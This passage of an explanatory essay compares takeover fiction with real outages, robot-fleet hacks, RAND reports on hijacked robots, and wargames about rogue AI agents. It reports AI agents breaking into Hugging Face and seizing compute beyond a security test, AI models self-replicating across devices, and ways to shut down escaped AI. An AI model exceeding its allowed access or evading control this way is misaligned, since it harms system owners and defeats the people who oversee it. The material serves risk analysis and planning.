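The Machine fails gradually. The music develops strange noises, the bath water begins to smell and the artificial fruit goes mouldy. People complain at first, then get used to each fault. Eventually they learn that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair, and nothing exists to repair it. The lights and air fail, the screens go dead, and the people underground die. A few outcasts survive on the surface, where they live without the Machine.

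Everyone dies together because they all depend on the same thing, not because an enemy or a machine intends it. The outcasts have the same role as the Galactica and the Enterprise-D, but they cannot rescue anyone else.

### Recurring hopes and fears

Stories with very different plots often draw on the same few fears. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and identifies four hopes, each paired with a parallel fear. The idea of control connects the hope and fear in each pair. The last column of the table applies these pairs to the stories above.

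| Hope | Parallel fear | Story that fits the fear |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | *Star Trek: Picard*, where crew members become drones |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | *R.U.R.*, where people stop having children once robots do all the work |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil people's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to one another | *The Machine Stops*, where people seldom meet |
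| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: machines that turn against people | *Colossus*, where a weapon against one enemy ends up ruling both sides |

The pairs describe what people want and fear from machines, but not how the machines act together. *R.U.R.* and *I, Robot* both contain an uprising, but it spreads by leaflet in the first and through a software link in the second. Cave and Dihal also argue that such ideas can affect how people develop, use and regulate AI, even when the ideas have little to do with the real technology. Another study, *Scary Robots*, asked members of the public to judge eight claims about AI drawn from the framework.

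### The case against reading fiction as a forecast

Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, argues that the survey loses cultural and historical detail by putting so many works into broad categories, and that it ignores the difference between fiction and nonfiction by combining them. Unlike a novelist who invents a machine revolt, for example, a writer who predicts one can be wrong about the future. This difference matters less if the aim is only to find which hopes and fears recur, since both kinds of work express them.

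Heffernan's larger concern is people who treat stories as predictions. She traces the fear of a machine takeover partly to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel in which a society worries that machines will evolve and take control, so it destroys every invention of the previous 271 years. Butler later explained that he was making fun of misleading analogies. But in 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing cited the novel when he wrote that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Heffernan thinks Turing took the satire literally, and that later researchers and technology companies have repeated his mistake. In her view, fear of rogue machines distracts people from the social and environmental damage that the AI industry causes.

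She makes a good case that fiction influenced these predictions, but they could still be true. Turing also gave his own reasons, which were that thinking machines would not die and could improve by talking to one another. Researchers have to judge such reasons by studying real machines, and the same applies to the reassuring parts of the stories. The Galactica's survival is no evidence that unconnected machines are safer, because the writers decided which ship would survive.

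## Do the stories match the way networks fail?

Writers can make a machine takeover succeed or fail as the plot requires, but they have to explain how the machines act together. The table compares those explanations with how real networks behaved in the outages, attacks and tests described earlier.

| | In the stories | In real networks |
|---|---|---|
| Common purpose | A shared grievance, a central computer's decision or an enemy's plan | None in the accidents; in most attacks and tests, a person chose the goal |
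| Acting at the same time | Usually sudden, though gradual in *Westworld* and *The Machine Stops* | Sudden where machines shared software or a service; slower where queues or overloads built up |
| Channel | Leaflets, a link to the maker, a common program | Updates, servers, shared support staff and, in tests, short-range radio |
| What machines do after failing | Attack people or obey a new master | Mostly stop, crash or wait for help |
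| What people do | Fight, flee or secretly help the enemy | Write the faulty rules, answer the calls for help and make the repairs |
| Recovery | Immediate once somebody destroys the central computer, or never | Hours or days to restore service, sometimes years to remove the flaw |

### Shared channels and failed repairs

The most realistic part of *I, Robot* is how the maker's computer takes over the new robots, through their daily update link. CrowdStrike's faulty file reached millions of computers in the same way, although nobody meant any harm. In *Battlestar Galactica*, an enemy uses a common navigation program in a similar way. The Galactica escapes because its crew never loaded the program, much as Mac and Linux computers escaped the CrowdStrike crash.

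Stories without a villain can match real failures even more closely. In *The Machine Stops*, the apparatus that repairs everything else breaks down. Repairs also stalled after the CrowdStrike update and at AWS, because they depended on systems that had failed. In *Westworld*, the staff lock themselves in by cutting the power, and the Iberian grid's automatic defences also had a harmful side effect.

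Some writers also noticed that a reassuring sign can be misleading, like the punctual mail boat in *R.U.R.* High trading volume was similarly misleading in the 2010 market crash.

### Machines that stop instead of attacking

Fleet failures have mostly left machines stopped or confused. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* mentions blocked traffic in San Antonio, Los Angeles, Atlanta, San Francisco and Wuhan. The machines need no plan to stop, because designers build stopping in as a fallback.

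Machines have occasionally moved together on false orders, but people gave those orders. In 2022, according to InsideEVs, hackers tampered with the navigation systems of a Moscow ride-hailing company and sent dozens of taxis to the same place, causing a huge traffic jam.

A single joint action needs very little communication. If a false update programs 100 delivery robots to drive to one junction at nine o'clock, they can do it with their radios off once they have the update. A campaign that lasts for days is much harder, because the robots have to respond to blocked roads, flat batteries and people who fight back. Suppose 1,000 hijacked robots each have a 5% chance every hour of dropping out for good. After 24 hours, about 290 would be left (1,000 × 0.95²⁴). To replace the lost robots, the hijackers would need depots, repairs and working links, which the operator would be trying to cut off.

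The machines would also have to agree on what to do, and the limit on faulty members in the generals problem applies to rebels as much as to a delivery fleet. The robots of *R.U.R.* would face this difficulty because they have no central computer. A single commander who signs every order would avoid most of it, but would also give the defenders one obvious target.

Whether destroying that target ends the attack depends on where the harmful instructions are stored. The robots in *I, Robot* stop as soon as the central computer is destroyed, while the one in *The Terminator* carries on without it. Both outcomes are realistic. Repairing the servers was enough to shut Jason Hughes out of Tesla's fleet, but withdrawing CrowdStrike's file did not help the computers that already had it.

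Cutting the electricity, a popular last resort, could also be slow. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that US officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. Officials would first have to find the computers running it. Those computers might then keep going on backup power, as data centres did when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. If the companies involved refused to act, the most realistic route would be through the courts.

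*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. All the outages described earlier were recoverable, some at great cost. *Colossus* is a case of the second kind, because its designers never regain control.

### Does the record make a takeover implausible?

Real machines usually stop when something goes wrong, but that doesn't make a takeover implausible. Most of the recorded failures were accidents, and accidents can break the links that a takeover would need. For example, a robotaxi that loses its server may stop in its lane. An attacker who wants to steer the car would keep the server connection working, so nothing would trigger the car's fallback state. The stoppages show how machines respond to missing or confusing input, but they are a poor guide to how machines would respond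 to convincing false orders.

A short record can't rule out rare events either. Suppose robot fleets have operated for a total of 100 fleet-years without a takeover. If each fleet had a 3% chance of a takeover each year, the chance of seeing none would still be about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰). Among 100 fleets, that risk would mean about three takeovers a year.

Security tests are more informative because the testers behave like attackers. They have already demonstrated several of the steps a takeover would need. IOActive reached a whole fleet through one lawnmower, and Darknavy passed an infection between two robots. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes flaws that could let Shark robot vacuums command each other. None of these tests involved keeping control of a fleet while its operator fought back, which is probably the hardest part of a takeover.

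More capable AI could make some of these steps easier. A mixture of makes slows a worm because an attacker normally has to adapt the code to each one, but Giuseppe Serio of Upstream, a vehicle-security company, told Tom's Guide that AI could increasingly do this work. The article, *How AI worms could threaten cars and drones*, describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which small AI models copied themselves across Android TV boxes and smart ovens. Serio added that the models were slow, needed considerable resources and ran under simplified conditions. The experiment did not show that they could spread between cars or robots.

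A shared task can give AI agents a common goal, so they can act together without a grievance. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to solve a security test. OpenAI called the behaviour unintended. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the agents also took control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing equipment, but such events had so far stayed in cyberspace.

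Forecasts differ widely. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) reports a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies add more safeguards. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. Fleet stoppages don't show which view is right, because no AI agent of that kind was running the cars.

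### Musk's fleet-wide hack

Elon Musk had a human attacker in mind when he discussed the hacking of a whole fleet with US governors in July 2017. Governor Doug Burgum of North Dakota asked how Tesla protected its cars, and Musk replied that somebody who hacked all the autonomous Teslas could send them to Rhode Island as a prank, and that this would be the end of the company (Brown, *Elon Musk Just Revealed Why a Mass Tesla Hack is 'Impossible'*). Highways Magazine's *Musk fears a fleet-wide hack of driverless vehicles* (2017) quotes him as calling a fleet-wide hack "my top concern from a security standpoint". At the same meeting he also spoke about a different fear, robots going down the street and killing people (Rindels, *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future*).

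Electrek quotes him describing two safeguards. A button that no software could override would let passengers take control of the car and cut its link to the servers. Important parts such as the powertrain would have their own encryption, so someone who broke into the car could not control them.

The button would not help in an empty car, like the Teslas that crash in *Leave the World Behind*. It would also need a different design in a robotaxi without a steering wheel, because a passenger could stop the car but not drive it.

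Separate encryption does not help if an attacker can use a command that the car is designed to obey. Hughes had demonstrated this to Tesla's head of software security during a phone call four months before Musk spoke. Electrek recounts that Hughes used the Summon feature from his home in North Carolina to move a car in California. Summon's range of only a few dozen feet protected people better than encryption inside the car would have. The Moscow taxis are the closest real match to the prank Musk described, although their drivers could have ignored the directions.

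### RAND on hijacked robots

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) examine a more extreme version of this threat in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, published by RAND, an American research organisation. They warn that a single software update might one day make millions of robots obey an enemy. They consider attackers ranging from lone criminals to hostile states, as well as AI agents that nobody controls. In their worst example, hijacked machines attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while driverless vehicles keep emergency crews away. The attack would affect a third of the country's container capacity and an area where about a million people live or work.

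This scenario assumes that developers have created artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. It also assumes that many robots can move freely, handle objects and run such an AI on board, and that these robots share a vulnerability an attacker can exploit on a large scale. The Unitree flaws make a shared vulnerability easy to believe. AGI is much less certain, and Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about when it might arrive. Some of the danger does not depend on AGI, because stationary cars alone could break up Manhattan's road network.

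They also expect robots' benefits to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think existing security practices could reduce the risks if makers applied them properly. IOActive's tests suggest that many makers do not. The table lists some of the paper's proposed safeguards and how each would work against a hijacking and in the failures and tests described earlier.

| Safeguard | Against a hijacking | In recorded failures and tests |
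|---|---|---|
| Updates only at wired charging stations | Blocks updates sent by radio, but not a false update from the maker's server | Would slow the spread of a faulty update |
| Wireless signals only from authorised controllers | Keeps out strangers, but not somebody with a stolen login | Might have blocked the radio attack between robots |
| Safe shutdown that avoids people first, then infrastructure | Works only if the hijacker has not disabled it | Might have cleared some roads in Wuhan, if the cars could still drive |
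| A beacon that reports the robot's status | A hijacked robot could send a false report | Could have warned emergency crews about stalled cars |
| No AGI in robot controllers | Limits what a hijacked robot can do | No effect, because none of the failures involved AGI |

Wired updates would slow the spread of a false update. If 10,000 robots each charge once every eight hours, at evenly spaced times, a false update reaches 2,500 of them in two hours and all of them in eight. The delay helps only if somebody notices the problem and stops the update in that time.

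The safeguards also conflict with one another. Vermeer and colleagues suggest banning most wireless reception but requiring channels for human controllers, shutdown orders and keep-away signals. Each exception gives attackers another possible way in, and one who stole the key for shutdown orders could stop a whole fleet in traffic.

The paper finds few restrictions that would avoid a serious economic cost, because the abilities that make a robot useful also make it dangerous when hijacked. It therefore recommends giving each robot only the abilities its job requires, since a hijacked robot vacuum can do far less harm than a hijacked humanoid. Bans would be hard to enforce because malicious makers could ignore them, and honest ones might follow their wording without achieving their purpose. Vermeer and colleagues would still ban the civilian sale of armed, general-purpose robots with AGI,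 and they urge governments to act while designs are still cheap to change.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also asked officials and analysts to respond to an imagined attack by AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of this exercise, which began in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people played senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 participants across the four groups, 17 were current or former officials and 33 were analysts.

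At the start, a cyberattack has struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both at once, so the players wanted a faster way to identify an attacker. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting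 critical infrastructure.

All four groups wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which machines were in use, which were most at risk, or how to coordinate with so many companies, some of them foreign. Some players suggested building a physical switch into each machine, because an intruder might disable a software switch. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights. Players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since people might wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

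A two-hour role-play cannot show how likely such an attack is, because the designers wrote it into the scenario. It also cannot show that a targeted shutdown would work, only that the players wanted one. The groups were small and differed in makeup. One was all officials, while another had 11 analysts and one official. The designers also made small changes to the scenario between runs. Smith and colleagues call their findings an initial view. In future runs, they may give players a way to identify the attacker quickly, to help test whether that changes the outcome.

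The players also received a definite answer after a week. The public can wait far longer for one after a real failure, as in Wuhan. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, even though the agents were its own.

A later RAND report with the same main title, *Infinite Potential*, draws on 26 games played in five other scenarios between June 2025 and February 2026.

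### Battlestar Galactica and modern armed forces

The Diplomat's *What Modern Militaries Can Learn From Battlestar Galactica* (2013) uses the series to argue that networks expose armed forces to disaster unless commanders plan for an enemy who exploits or breaks them. In the series, most crews are easy targets because they have lost the habit of fighting without networks. The essay accepts that forces will use satellite navigation and other advanced technology, but says they should work out how an enemy might disrupt it and practise without it.

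Its historical examples are better evidence than the plot. In 1940, the German army passed through weak spots in the French defences and left nearly intact French units cut off from one another and unable to fight effectively. In the Pacific, American forces bypassed Japanese island bases that depended on supplies brought by sea and air. In both cases, the attackers won by cutting connections, so a commander who disconnects units to keep out viruses has to make sure that each can work alone.

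The essay makes isolation look easier than the series does. It claims that the Galactica quickly contains any virus, but the one that gets aboard in "Scattered" stays hidden for weeks.

Commenters on Slashdot's *What Modern Militaries Can Learn From Battlestar Galactica* (2013), which quotes the essay, disagreed about whether real forces needed its advice. One who had served recalled practising with flares and signal flags in case the radios failed. Another, who had taught navigation by the stars at a US Air Force school that had since closed, wrote that nobody used the skill any more. Their accounts are unverified, but both agreed that such skills need regular practice.

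### Does such fiction help planners?

Planners can use invented crises to prepare for events that have never happened. Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter. Their own exercise supports this, because it took only two hours to show that the players had no list of machines to shut down. Such a list would also help after a faulty update or a blackout. RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026) describes another wargame, in which several kinds of infrastructure fail during a war abroad. The game raised the problem of emergencies that last longer than response systems can cope with, which a small test of one machine would not reveal.

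Lawson (2026) argues in *The Day After 2* that scenarios of this type often mislead policymakers. He traces RAND's "Day After" method, which inspired the Robot Insurgency exercise, to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear war. RAND applied the method to cyberattacks in the 1990s. One study, published in 1996, presented a scenario in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson writes that in the actual war with Iran, cyberattacks had so far been Iran's least effective response.

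In Lawson's view, these scenarios treat catastrophe as inevitable and assume that the public will panic. News media then report the scenarios as evidence of a threat, and companies can use them to persuade lawmakers to adopt policies that benefit the companies. The Robot Insurgency exercise fits part of this description, since some players worried about panic and all of them had to accept the catastrophe as given. But Lawson also considers contingency planning important and acknowledges that researchers are making wargames more systematic.

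Stories can also draw attention to the wrong sort of event. Most takeover plots build towards a single crisis, whereas RAND (2026) suggests that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. A city that prepared only for a robot uprising might neglect the hotline its ambulance dispatchers use when a robotaxi blocks the road.

A scenario is therefore most useful when it leads to measures that would also help in ordinary failures. Backup systems, which all four groups wanted, would help in such failures. The electromagnetic pulse weapons discussed as a way to attack the rogue agents would not, because they could destroy equipment people would need for the recovery. An operator can also turn a plot into a drill, for example by timing how long its staff take to cut a compromised server off from every car and recording what the cars do next.
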